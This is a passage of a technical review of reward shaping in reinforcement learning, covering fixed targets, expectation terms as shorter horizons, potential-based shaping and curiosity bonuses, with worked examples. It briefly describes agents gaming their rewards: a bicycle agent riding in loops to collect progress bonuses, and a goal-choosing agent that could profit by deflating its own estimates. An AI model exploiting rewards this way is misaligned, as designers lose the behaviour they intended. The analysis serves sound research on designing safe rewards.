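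In the tasks where the arms never changed, Dubey and colleagues set each arm's value to the average of its results so far, so the first pull of an arm replaced its starting value with the result of that pull. With well-separated arms and the best fixed target, 3.5, the agent almost always pulled each of the ten arms once. After that, the target had no influence on its choices, and the agent pulled the arm with the best average. A target of 5 would have produced nearly the same behaviour, so the exact figure of 3.5 matters little.

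The changing target did better on this task because it led the agent to retry arms whose first payment had been low by chance. The target rose from 2 to 3.5 over the first 200 pulls. An arm the agent had tried only once, at the beginning, kept a value of its payment minus 2, while the value of the arm in use fell towards its average payment minus 3.5. The neglected arm therefore gained up to 1.5 points on the arm in use, which was often enough to make the agent try it again.

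In the task with constantly drifting arms, the target rose by 0.005 at every step, so an arm that the agent has not pulled for n steps has a bonus of 0.005n over the arm in use. This bonus depends on how long ago the agent last pulled the arm, which suits a task where old information goes out of date. In the standard UCB rule, the bonus depends mainly on how often the agent has pulled the arm.

If an arm's average reward is g below the best arm's, then at a learning rate of 0.1, each pull lowers its value by about 0.1g relative to the best arm. The rising target takes 0.1g/0.005 = 20g steps to offset this drop, so the agent pulls the arm about once every 20g steps. It pulls an arm that is 5 points worse about once in 100 steps, and one that is half a point worse about once in 10. If a worse arm improves enough to become the best, the next few pulls raise its value and the agent stays with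 it.

This way of exploring loses little reward. Losing g points every 20g steps averages 0.05 points per step, however bad the arm is, so nine arms together lose 0.45 points per step. The objective-only agent chose at random on a tenth of its pulls. Over the agent's life, a random arm gives on average about 7.5 points less than the best one, so these pulls lost about 0.75 points per step. The difference of 0.3 points per step adds up to roughly 1,500 points over 5,000 pulls, well over half of the 2,390 by which the rising target won. The objective-only agent's higher learning rate, which makes its estimates noisier, may explain much of the rest.

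The target has to rise at a speed that suits the task. If it rose twice as fast, the agent would check every arm twice as often and lose twice as much reward by checking.

### When episodes can end

The derivation assumes that the deductions continue forever. But many tasks consist of episodes that end when the agent reaches a goal, fails or gives up, so the total deduction depends on how long the episode lasts.

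Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 1 in ten steps or quit after one step with nothing, and a target of 0.2 is subtracted from its reward at each step. Ignoring discounting, reaching the goal gives a total training reward of 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.0, while quitting gives −0.2. The objective rewards are 1 and 0, so the target has reversed the designer's ranking, and further experience will only make the agent more certain to quit. Any target above 1/9 has the same effect here.

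The problem arises because Q-learning gives a finished episode a value of zero. On the shifted scale, zero is the value of receiving the target forever. With a target of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent treats every ending as worth 20, so a goal worth 1 adds little by comparison. A designer can fix this by giving the end of every episode a value of −ρ/(1 − γ), which here is −20. Quitting then comes to −0.2 − 0.99 × 20 = −20, and reaching the goal comes to about −19.1, the same gap as without a target. Starting the action values at 20 and leaving the rewards unchanged also avoids the problem.

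Adding a fixed amount to every reward causes the opposite problem. With a bonus of 0.2 per step, wandering forever is worth 20 and going straight to the goal is worth about 2.8, so the agent learns never to finish.

A deduction does no such harm in a maze where an episode can end only at the single goal. A penalty for each step then favours the shortest route, as the designer would want. Designers of such tasks often use this penalty, which has the useful side effect of making untried actions look attractive.

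### From tables to neural networks

A table needs an entry for every state, which is impossible for a robot whose joints can be at any angle. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates action values from a description of the state. A new network usually gives estimates close to zero. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, point out that zero is the lowest value an action could have in tasks with only positive rewards. Any action that has earned a reward then looks better than one the agent has never tried.

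Subtracting a target corrects this without changing the network. In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) worked out, for neural networks, the equivalence between shifting rewards and changing starting values, extending a result that Wiewiora and others published for tables in 2003. They added a constant b to every reward, so subtracting a target ρ means setting b = −ρ. A positive b lowers the effective starting values by b/(1 − γ), so the agent tends to avoid anything unfamiliar.

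The first test was a maze with a reward only at the far corner. In mazes of up to 10 squares a side, an agent with a negative shift did about as well as one that explored at random. In mazes of 15 and 20 squares a side, where random exploration seldom reaches the goal, the agent with the shift did clearly better.

They then tried shifts in both directions on simulated robots. HalfCheetah is a running robot, which in this version earned a reward of 1 only on steps where it moved forward fast enough. Humanoid is a human-shaped robot that has to walk. Fetch is a robot arm that has to reach a given place or push an object there. Hopper and Walker are one-legged and two-legged robots. In those two tasks, the agent learned only from recordings of other agents.

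| Task | Negative shift | Positive shift | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −0.5: learned faster | +0.5: learned more slowly | 8 |
| Humanoid | −5: final score about 60% higher | +5: learned more slowly, lower final score | 8 |
| Fetch | −1 until success, then 0 (the usual rewards) | 0 until success, then 1: learned much more slowly | 4 |
| Hopper and Walker, from recordings | learned less well | +8 in most cases: learned better | 10 |

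The HalfCheetah result is the easiest to interpret because HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so the agent can't gain anything by shortening or prolonging them. The two shifts had opposite effects on learning speed, as the equivalence predicts.

The Humanoid shift matches the pattern in the grid worlds, since good agents in earlier research had earned about 5 per step. But in the standard version of this task, an episode ends when the robot falls, so an agent that earned less than 5 per step could have increased its training reward by falling over immediately. The shift still helped. The equivalence does not explain why, because it assumes a task that never ends.

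### When pessimism helps

An agent that learns only from recordings can't test its guesses, so if it overestimates an action that the recordings don't contain, it never corrects the mistake and may build its whole policy on that action. Adding a positive constant to every reward counters this optimism by making untested actions look poor. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 8 to every reward is equivalent to starting all the values at −800.

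Sun and colleagues applied the shift to two methods already designed to avoid this mistake. BCQ restricts the agent to actions that resemble those in the data, and CQL lowers the estimated values of other actions. With BCQ, scores rose and then fell during training because the policy overfit the limited data, and a positive shift reduced the fall. With CQL, the size of the shift mattered more. On one Hopper dataset, a shift of 1 was enough and larger shifts lowered scores, while on one Walker dataset, a shift of 50 worked best.

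Pessimism may not be the only cause of these gains. Hopper and Walker episodes normally end when the robot falls, so adding 8 points per step also rewards the robot for staying upright, while a negative shift penalizes it for doing so. Both explanations predict the observed results. A test on recordings of a task with fixed-length episodes would help distinguish them.

Sun and colleagues looked for a method for robots that learn by practice that would not need a different shift for every task. They trained three value networks on the same stored experience, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random to guide the policy during each episode. This method beat TD3, a standard method for continuous control, on all five robots tested, with ten runs each. On most of the robots it also beat versions of TD3 with three value networks and no shifts, so the gain did not come just from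 having more networks. Using seven networks, or shifts of up to 1 in either direction, made little difference.

### Curiosity bonuses as accidental shifts

A reward can contain a constant that nobody intended as a target. *Random network distillation*, a popular method for encouraging curiosity, trains one network to imitate another whose settings are random and fixed. The agent receives a bonus equal to the imitation error, which is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent revisits them.

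At the start of training everything is unfamiliar, so the bonus is close to 1 everywhere. Sun and colleagues recognised this as a positive shift, which should discourage exploration when the agent most needs it. They tested the idea with DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, on four navigation tasks and one in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Adding the usual bonus made DQN perform worse on all five. Subtracting 1 from the bonus, so that it was never positive, made DQN perform better than it did with no bonus, and subtracting 1.5 helped further.

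An agent receives a curiosity bonus only after it tries something new, and it may never do that if it always picks the action it values most. A negative shift makes new actions attractive before the agent first tries them. Once it has tried one, the bonus helps it judge whether the place it has reached is worth learning more about.

Designers still have to tune the size of the shift. In these tasks, subtracting between 1 and 2.5 worked well, but subtracting much more made the agent explore for too long, just as a high target did in the corridor. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing the constant. The grid world results suggest starting slightly below the reward per step that a good policy would earn, but a designer may not know that figure for a new task.

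Neural networks also weaken the optimism. In a table, an untried action keeps its starting value until the agent tries it, but in a network, each update also changes the estimates for other states. Disappointing rewards in familiar states can therefore lower the values of states the agent has never visited. A fixed target has the same weakness, since it is equivalent to an optimistic start. Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues warn in *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control* that optimism can quickly disappear from a deep network in this way. They propose measuring how far each state and action is from those the agent has already experienced, and keeping the values of distant ones high until the agent has tried them.

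## Subtracting what the agent expected from an action

The expectation term, r − Q(s,a), subtracts the agent's estimate of an action's value from the reward for taking it. Unlike a fixed target, which lowers every reward by the same amount, this estimate differs between actions and changes as the agent learns. Subtracting it makes the agent give less weight to future rewards.

### A lower discount factor

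Let R stand for the part of the training reward that does not involve the estimate, (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)r − w₃ρ. The update that Dubey and colleagues used is then

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ R − w₂Q(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Q(s,a) appears twice in the brackets, with a total weight of 1 + w₂. Taking that factor outside gives

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(1 + w₂) [ R/(1 + w₂) + (γ/(1 + w₂)) max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

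This is ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂), a learning rate of α(1 + w₂) and a reward of R/(1 + w₂). The rearrangement is exact, so both forms of the update produce the same table after every step.

An agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, is a common measure of how far ahead it looks. With the discount factor used in the simulations, γ = 0.99, the expectation term greatly shortens this horizon.

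| Weight on expectations, w₂ | Effective discount factor | Effective horizon | Worth of a reward of 1, ten steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 steps | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 2.6 steps | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 2.1 steps | 0.001 |

The published results agree with the algebra. In the four-square corridor, with both relative terms at a weight of 1 and a target of 0.95, food gives R = 2 − 0.95 = 1.05. Staying on the food is then worth 1.05/(1 + 1 − 0.99) = 1.05/1.01, which is the 1.04 that Dubey and colleagues report. The bandit tasks have no next state to discount, so the expectation term can change only the scale of the rewards and the learning rate. This fits its small effect in those tasks.

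*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) had already made the same rearrangement in the opposite direction. It starts from an agent with a lowered discount factor and shows that the agent learns exactly as if it had the full discount factor plus a penalty of λ times the square of each value estimate. This penalty pulls each estimate down by 2λQ, so it matches an expectation term with w₂ = 2λ. The paper proves the equivalence for methods that estimate the value of a given policy, but the step is the same for Q-learning.

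### Why it helped in the grids

After the food moves away, the value of staying on the empty square shrinks by a fraction α(1 − γ + w₂) at each step. At a learning rate of 0.1, it shrinks by 0.1% per step without the expectation term and by 9.1% with a weight w₂ of 0.9. The best expectation-only agent in the moving-food world used a weight of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.9, so it lost 82% of the value in one step.

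Part of that speed comes from the learning rate, which the term raised from 0.9 to 1.71. A rate above 1 moves the agent's estimate past the latest result, here by 71% of the gap between the old estimate and that result. This did little harm in the grids, where food always gives the same reward, but it would magnify the noise in a task with variable rewards. Once the agent also had a comparison term, the best weight on expectations in this world was only 0.1.

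The shorter horizon also explains why the agent with both relative terms kept to the correct route in the corridor, even with the excessive target of 0.6. For the comparison agent, the value of an unrewarded square can sink towards −0.6/0.01 = −60. With both terms at a weight of 1, it can't sink below −0.6/1.01, or about −0.59. In s₁, the comparison agent's value for the correct move falls by 27 before it settles, and it ends up only 0.33 above the value of going left. With both terms, the value of the correct move falls by 0.32 and ends up 0.14 above the value of going left. The agent with both terms therefore needs far fewer tries to tell the two moves apart.

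In the large grid, where the target was tiny, subtracting expectations more likely helped by making detours worth much less than direct routes. Suppose the agent is next to the food but has settled on a route that takes three steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, that route is worth 98% as much as stepping straight onto the food. The comparison agent's learning rate was 0.5, so each accidental direct step closes half the gap to that move's true value, and the agent needs six of them before it values the direct move above the detour. For the best agent with both relative terms, which had a weight of 0.6 on expectations, the detour is worth only 38% as much as the direct move, so one accidental step is enough.

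A designer could get the benefits of the expectation term by lowering the discount factor. If Dubey and colleagues had also searched over discount factors and allowed learning rates of up to 1.8, the objective-only category would have included an equivalent of every expectation-only agent. They acknowledge that they did not study in detail how discounting interacts with expectations and comparisons.

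### A near reward and a far one

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 on the fourth step, with no rewards after that. The objective-only agent values the later reward at 3 × 0.99³ = 2.91, so it waits. An agent with a weight of 0.9 on expectations values it at 3 × 0.52³, or about 0.42, so it takes the 1. The expectation term also rescales both rewards, but by the same factor, so this doesn't affect the choice. The agent stops waiting once the weight rises above about 0.43. At a weight of 0.9, it would wait only if the later reward were more than 7.

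More experience doesn't correct this choice, because the expectation term, unlike a fixed target, can change which policy is best. A small enough weight on the expectation term may be harmless. As Amit and colleagues recount, David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite task has a discount factor above which the best policy also earns the highest long-run average reward. But that threshold depends on the task, and designers seldom know it.

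An agent with a short horizon also gives less weight to later losses. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026), one branch of a fork gives a reward of 10 at once, while the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second branch is worth about 0.5, so the agent takes the 10. With a discount factor of 0.52, the second branch is worth about 12.5, so the agent chooses it, even though its rewards sum to zero.

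The loss can be much larger than that. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a task in which a greedy action gives a reward of 1 at every step, but taking it even once brings a large penalty at the end. A learner that counts rewards only up to a cut-off before the penalty always takes the greedy action, however large the penalty is. Discounting shrinks a distant penalty without removing it, but at a discount factor of 0.52, a penalty of 1,000 twelve steps away counts as only 0.4. The agent would still take the greedy action, and by the time the penalty counted for much, it would be too late to avoid.

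This drawback could not show up in the grid worlds because they had only one source of food at a time. With no smaller reward nearby, the quickest route to the food is the best plan at almost any discount factor. The poison squares did make the agent trade off a possible nearby loss against a more distant gain. By a rough calculation, an agent with a weight of 0.9 that is seven or more steps from the food would stay put rather than risk slipping into poison. But only two of the 49 squares were poison, so the agent could often walk around them.

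The value table also helped to hide the problem, because a table can store very small differences in value exactly. At a discount factor of 0.52, food 12 steps away is worth about 0.0004 and food 13 steps away about 0.0002. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) describes a test in which an agent had to learn to go left along a chain of 50 states, which is the best policy at every discount factor. With a table, the agent did well at all of them. When neighbouring states shared some of their estimates, as they do in a neural network, it failed below a certain discount factor, and that threshold was higher when more states shared an estimate. An agent with a neural network might therefore do badly with a large expectation weight even in a world with one source of food.

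### When a shorter horizon is worth the cost

An agent that has seen little of its world estimates distant rewards poorly, so it may do better to ignore them than to trust them. Jiang and colleagues studied this in 2015 with agents that plan using a model learned from data. As *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, they proved that a lower discount factor restricts the agent to a simpler set of policies, which keeps it from fitting noise in the data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the idea by keeping the rewards fixed and generating random rules for how actions lead to new states. The number of different policies that were best under at least one set of rules grew gradually with the discount factor.

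Jiang and colleagues found that intermediate discount factors did best, and that the best value rose as the model became more accurate. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how long training examples should be for agents that operate a computer terminal. It shows that, under its assumptions, extra expert data weakens the statistical penalty for long horizons and never makes the best horizon shorter.

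Amit and colleagues tested lower discount factors on simulated robots that had at most 200,000 steps of experience, with 20 runs per setting. They scored the robots on total undiscounted reward, so a higher score meant better performance on the original goal. With 200,000 steps, a discount factor of about 0.99 worked best, and with less experience, lower values generally did better. In small grids, lowering the discount factor helped less when the data covered some states much more than others. An ordinary penalty on the size of the estimates helped about as much there.

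An agent with little time can also do better with a low discount factor. In one of van Seijen and colleagues' tasks, the agent had 12 steps to collect a small object and a large one. With a high discount factor, it went for the large object first and ran out of time, but with a low discount factor, it took a shorter route and collected both. In another task, the agent had to accept a small loss before a large gain, and only high discount factors worked.

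Even where a shorter horizon helps, the best one is usually longer than the expectation term allows. Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 rewards in a 25 × 25 grid. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards were close together and about 32 when they were spread out, and it was longer still when there were fewer rewards. In a world of four rooms with a large reward that disappeared after a time, the best horizon was 128 steps. The smallest nonzero expectation weight that Dubey and colleagues tried gives a horizon of 10 steps.

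Mild discounting can hurt the performance of language models that work through many steps. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, the models completed 68%, 68% and 65% of the test tasks, from smallest to largest. Without discounting, they completed 72%, 78% and 79%. Discounting made success worth less the longer an attempt took, so the models learned to use fewer turns. Most of the drop in completed tasks was on medium and hard tasks that needed the extra steps. In Q-learning, an expectation weight of just 0.05 would lower the discount factor from 1 to 0.95.

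Sometimes the designer does want fewer steps. *GEM* (2025) describes a language model that guessed a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether to go higher or lower. Lower discount factors pushed it towards halving the range each time, which is the best strategy. But according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all language-model training leaves future rewards undiscounted.

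*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering the discount factor is not workable for long tasks with sparse rewards. Yet long horizons do make learning harder. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps of difficult robot tasks, and none of the methods solved all four tasks. The researchers attribute much of the failure to errors that build up because each value estimate relies on the next.

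Their remedy shortens the chain without discounting the future more heavily. The agent adds up the rewards for, say, 64 steps and then adds the estimate for the state it has reached, instead of adding one reward to the estimate for the next state. They tested this on a task like a combination lock, where one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. As the combination grew longer, the agent that used 64 steps kept working better than the one that used a single step, although neither discounted future rewards. The approach assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to the best over each short stretch.

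Designers can also make the short horizon temporary. Amit and colleagues note that some designers, including OpenAI in its system for the video game Dota 2, raise the discount factor as learning progresses. For an agent with an expectation term, the equivalent is to lower w₂ gradually to zero. The agent would learn about nearby rewards first, and by the end of training it would again prefer the 3 to the 1.

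## Rewarding a rise in expected success

The expectation term shortens the agent's horizon because it subtracts the value of the action the agent takes and adds nothing for the value of the state it reaches. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a bonus that includes both:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ, the *potential*, assigns a number to each state, such as a rough estimate of how close the agent is to success. The agent learns from r + F instead of r. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

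[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The value of every action in state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. This result is called the policy invariance theorem, and the method is called potential-based shaping.

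The theorem requires that the potential depend on the state and not on the action, and that the bonus use the agent's own discount factor. If episodes can end, the potential must be zero in every final state, because no later step subtracts it. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training, as long as the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving there.

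Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added bonus is safe if the designer knows nothing about the task's rewards or about how actions lead to new states. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this proof needs an extra assumption about the possible transitions. Later work weakened that assumption. In a single known task, other changes can be safe, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterised all of them.

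### A bonus worth circling for

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it a bonus for making progress. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recount in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*.

The same thing can happen in the four-square corridor. Suppose the episode ends with a reward of 1 when the agent reaches s₄, and the designer adds 0.1 for every step to the right. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to s₄ is worth 0.98 for the goal and 0.30 in bonuses, or 1.28 in total. Moving back and forth between s₁ and s₂ earns 0.1 on every other step. This is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5.0, so the agent will never finish the episode.

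If s₁, s₂ and s₃ have potentials of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the final state s₄ has a potential of 0, then moving from s₁ to s₂ gives a bonus of 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. Moving back gives a bonus of −0.1 one step later, which is discounted to −0.099, so the loop's bonuses sum to zero. On the direct route, the bonuses are 0.099, 0.098 and −0.2, and their discounted sum is also zero. The direct route is therefore again worth 0.98 and the loop 0.

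### Shaping as a choice of starting values

A fixed target corresponds to setting Φ = ρ/(1 − γ) in every state, which makes the bonus −ρ at every step. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the equivalence between a fixed target and an optimistic start extends to every potential.

The proof compares two Q-learning agents that go through the same sequence of steps. Agent A learns from r + F and starts with the table Q₀(s,a). Agent B learns from r alone and starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). Let D(s,a) be the total change in an entry since the start, which is zero for both agents at first. If the changes have been equal so far, agent A's next prediction error is

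r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′,a′) + D(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − D(s,a)

and agent B's is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) + D(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − D(s,a)

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both agents then make the same change to their tables, and the same holds at every later step. Their tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Both agents behave the same way under any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their values, including the usual rule of picking the best action with occasional random ones.

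If an agent stores its value estimates in a table, the designer can include the potential in the starting values instead of adding a bonus. With a neural network, it is hard to set each state's starting value separately, so adding a bonus is more practical.

Wiewiora also warns that a safe potential can still slow learning. When an agent has to find a goal, initial values below the true ones can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a world without randomness, optimistic initial values keep that growth polynomial.

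### What a good potential buys

The ideal potential is V*(s), the total reward that the best policy would earn from state s. With this potential, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero, and every other action has a negative value. The shaped rewards already reflect the long-term effects of each action, so the agent can tell good actions from bad ones by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew V* would not need to train the agent.

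In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) analysed how much a rough estimate helps. They assume that the designer has an estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's optimal value V*(s), and a factor β such that V*(s) never exceeds βṼ(s). Their agent learns a model of its world and plans with it, adding an exploration bonus for actions it has seldom tried. The estimate scales this bonus, so the agent explores less where there is little to gain. The agent also caps the value it assigns to each state at βṼ(s). If an action would be worse than the best alternative even if the states it leads to were worth their caps, the agent soon stops taking it, and so stops visiting any states it could reach only through that action.

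They measure *regret*, the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. The main part of their upper limit on regret grows with √(NAT), where N is the number of states the estimate has not ruled out, A is the number of actions and T is the number of episodes. Ruling out three quarters of the states therefore halves this part. The estimate also replaces a factor of H², where H is the number of steps in an episode, with βH times the largest value of Ṽ. In a maze with a single reward of 1, the new factor is roughly βH.

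In simulations, Gupta and colleagues made imperfect estimates by multiplying V* by a different random factor in each state. An agent given such an estimate learned with less regret than one without it in all three mazes. The gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, because the estimate ruled out the other half. It was much smaller when the agent started at the far end, where there was only one way to go. Errors of up to 50% made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning in the corridors.

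These results show that a good estimate helps, but the agent used the estimate in its exploration bonus and its caps, so the results don't show that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward would help as much. The caps are also riskier, because a cap that is too low somewhere along the best route can make the agent rule out that route permanently, whereas a bad potential only delays learning.

### Matching the potential to the reward and the starting values

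Even the ideal potential, V*, can fail to help if the agent's action values start too high or too low. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent this potential in a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the far corner. When all action values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. It learned the route when they started at zero, and did better when they started just below zero.

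The first update explains why. When the agent first tries an action, all the values involved still equal the starting value q. The action's value rises only if

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)q

If q is too high, even the right action looks disappointing, and the agent has to try everything repeatedly. If q is too low, a wrong action can look like an improvement, and the agent keeps repeating it.

Müller and Kudenko correct the mismatch by shifting the potential of every non-final state by the same amount. The shift adds a constant b = (1 − γ)q − r to the reward for each step, where r is the task's usual reward per step. They choose this constant, again a fixed target, so that an action's value rises on the first try exactly when its shaping bonus is positive. They tested three starting values and several shifts in a grid with rewards of 0 until the goal, and only the matching shift led to the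 best policy within 250,000 steps.

When the task instead gave −1 per step, the matching shift worked in some runs and failed in others. With a discount factor of 0.95 and initial values of zero, the shift lowered every ordinary potential by 20, so any ending, including one caused by the 250-step time limit, brought a bonus of about 20. The agent could not observe how much time had passed, and in some runs it kept returning to the square where time had once run out.

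The approach also worked with neural networks in two standard control tasks, with ten runs for each setting. In the first, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart for a reward of 1 per step, and the potential was higher the more upright the pole was. The agent learned faster with shifts of zero or below than without shaping, but failed almost completely with positive shifts. In the second, the agent had to drive an underpowered car out of a valley for a reward of −1 per step, with speed as the potential. It solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and did best with 1, the value the formula gives when q is zero.

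Discounting can also penalize progress. At a discount factor of 0.95, a step that raises the potential from 0.90 to 0.92 earns 0.95 × 0.92 − 0.90 = −0.026. Müller and Kudenko avoided this by using 32 to the power of the original potential as the new potential. The same step then multiplies the new potential by about 1.07, which outweighs the 5% discount.

### The agent's own estimate as the potential

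An agent that learns action values already has a rough estimate of V*, which improves as it learns. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, used it as the potential:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s,a)

The number η sets the strength of the shaping. Adamczyk and colleagues showed that, for a simpler learner that estimates only state values, the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the reward by 1 + η. Unlike the expectation term, the method leaves the discount factor unchanged, so the agent looks as far ahead as before.

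They proved that when values are stored in a table, learning settles on the right policy if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). State values end up divided by 1 + η, but the gaps between action values stay the same. With η = 2, for example, two actions worth 90 and 89 would instead have values of 30 and 29. The second pair may be easier for a network to tell apart, which could explain some of the benefit in large tasks.

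In a 7 × 7 grid with a discount factor of 0.8, the proof covers values of η up to 0.11. The best value was about three times that and cut the number of updates needed by roughly 20%. The researchers then added the method to DQN on 40 Atari games, with five runs of 10 million steps per setting. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. For each game, they also compared the best of six positive values of η against no shaping. The score improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but it fell in six. These per-game results overstate the benefit because the best value was chosen using the same runs.

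The best single setting for Atari was η ≈ 2. At the discount factor of 0.99 used there, the proof covers values of η only up to 0.005, so its guarantee doesn't apply to the settings that worked. Negative values, which the proof allows, made the networks perform worse.

### Potentials learned from advice

Designers often find it easier to say which actions are good than to assign a number to every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such advice into a potential. The agent learns a function Φ(s,a) for which γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) equals the reward the adviser would give. They reported that the method left the best policy unchanged as long as Φ started at zero.

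If the method works as intended, however, the shaping bonus ends up equal to the advice, and adding arbitrary advice to the reward can change the goal. Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the original proof. Because the potential Φ depends on the action, the telescoping sum of the bonuses leaves −Φ(s,a), which differs between actions. The agent has to add Φ(s,a) back before comparing actions. The proof added back the starting value of Φ, when it should have used the current one.

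They tested this in a 2 × 2 grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. An agent trained with the original method never learned the best route, even with more random exploration. Adding back the current Φ fixed that, but with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. As Φ grew during training, the correction subtracted more than the earlier bonuses had added.

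Their alternative, PIES, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns a separate value for following the advice and adds it to its ordinary action values only when choosing an action. The weight on this addition falls to zero over a set number of episodes. PIES sped up learning with good advice in a 20 × 20 grid and a pole-balancing task, and recovered from bad advice in the small grid. The researchers let the advice fade over 5 episodes when it was bad and 50 when it was good, a choice that requires knowing how good the advice is.

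### Agents that seek positive surprise

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses an agent's value estimate for a different purpose, to let the agent choose its own goals. Each goal g is a state the agent could try to reach, with a reward of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere. Gershman proposes that the agent should maximise its *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the errors

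δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where V̂ is the agent's current estimate of how much reward it will collect. Each error is the reward plus a shaping bonus with V̂ as the potential. If V̂ stays frozen while the agent acts, the sum telescopes to V(s) − V̂(s), the true value of its policy minus the estimate. The agent can't change the second part, so within a single goal, maximising expected prediction error is the same as maximising value.

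When the agent compares goals, the estimate no longer cancels, because each goal has its own estimate. Suppose the agent expects 0.9 from a familiar goal and would get 0.9, while it expects 0.1 from a new goal and would get 0.5 after some practice. The familiar goal scores 0 and the new one scores 0.4, so the agent moves on from the goal it has mastered to one it is still learning.

Gershman compares this to children's play. In an experiment by Chu and Schulz, most four- and five-year-olds told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, but children invited to make a game of it preferred pencils they had to jump for.

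Losing interest after mastery would be a defect in an agent whose goal was set by a designer. Gershman also considers a mixture, V(s) − (1 − α)V̂(s), where α lies between 0 and 1, so that a perfectly learned goal keeps a fraction α of its value.

The agent also has to forecast which goals will surprise it, which is difficult because an agent that knew its estimate was too low could correct the estimate. The useful forecasts are about how much the agent's policy will improve with practice. Gershman acknowledges that the proposal is not yet a practical algorithm.

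An agent that chooses its own rewards might make everything rewarding and do nothing. Gershman argues that expected prediction error guards against this self-deception. If every state were rewarding, the agent would come to expect the reward, and the errors would fall to zero. It could keep the errors large by learning slowly, but then it would collect less reward.

The first half of this argument is sound once the estimates have caught up, but the second half is weaker because lowering V̂ by 0.5 raises the agent's score by as much as earning 0.5 more. An agent that could influence its own estimates might therefore gain by forgetting a goal and mastering it again, a loophole much like the one in Rayo and Becker's model. In the mixture, lowering the estimate still raises the score by 1 − α per unit, and only ordinary value maximisation, with α = 1, removes the incentive completely. Gershman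 acknowledges in a footnote that people may differ in α and so in how prone they are to self-deception.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

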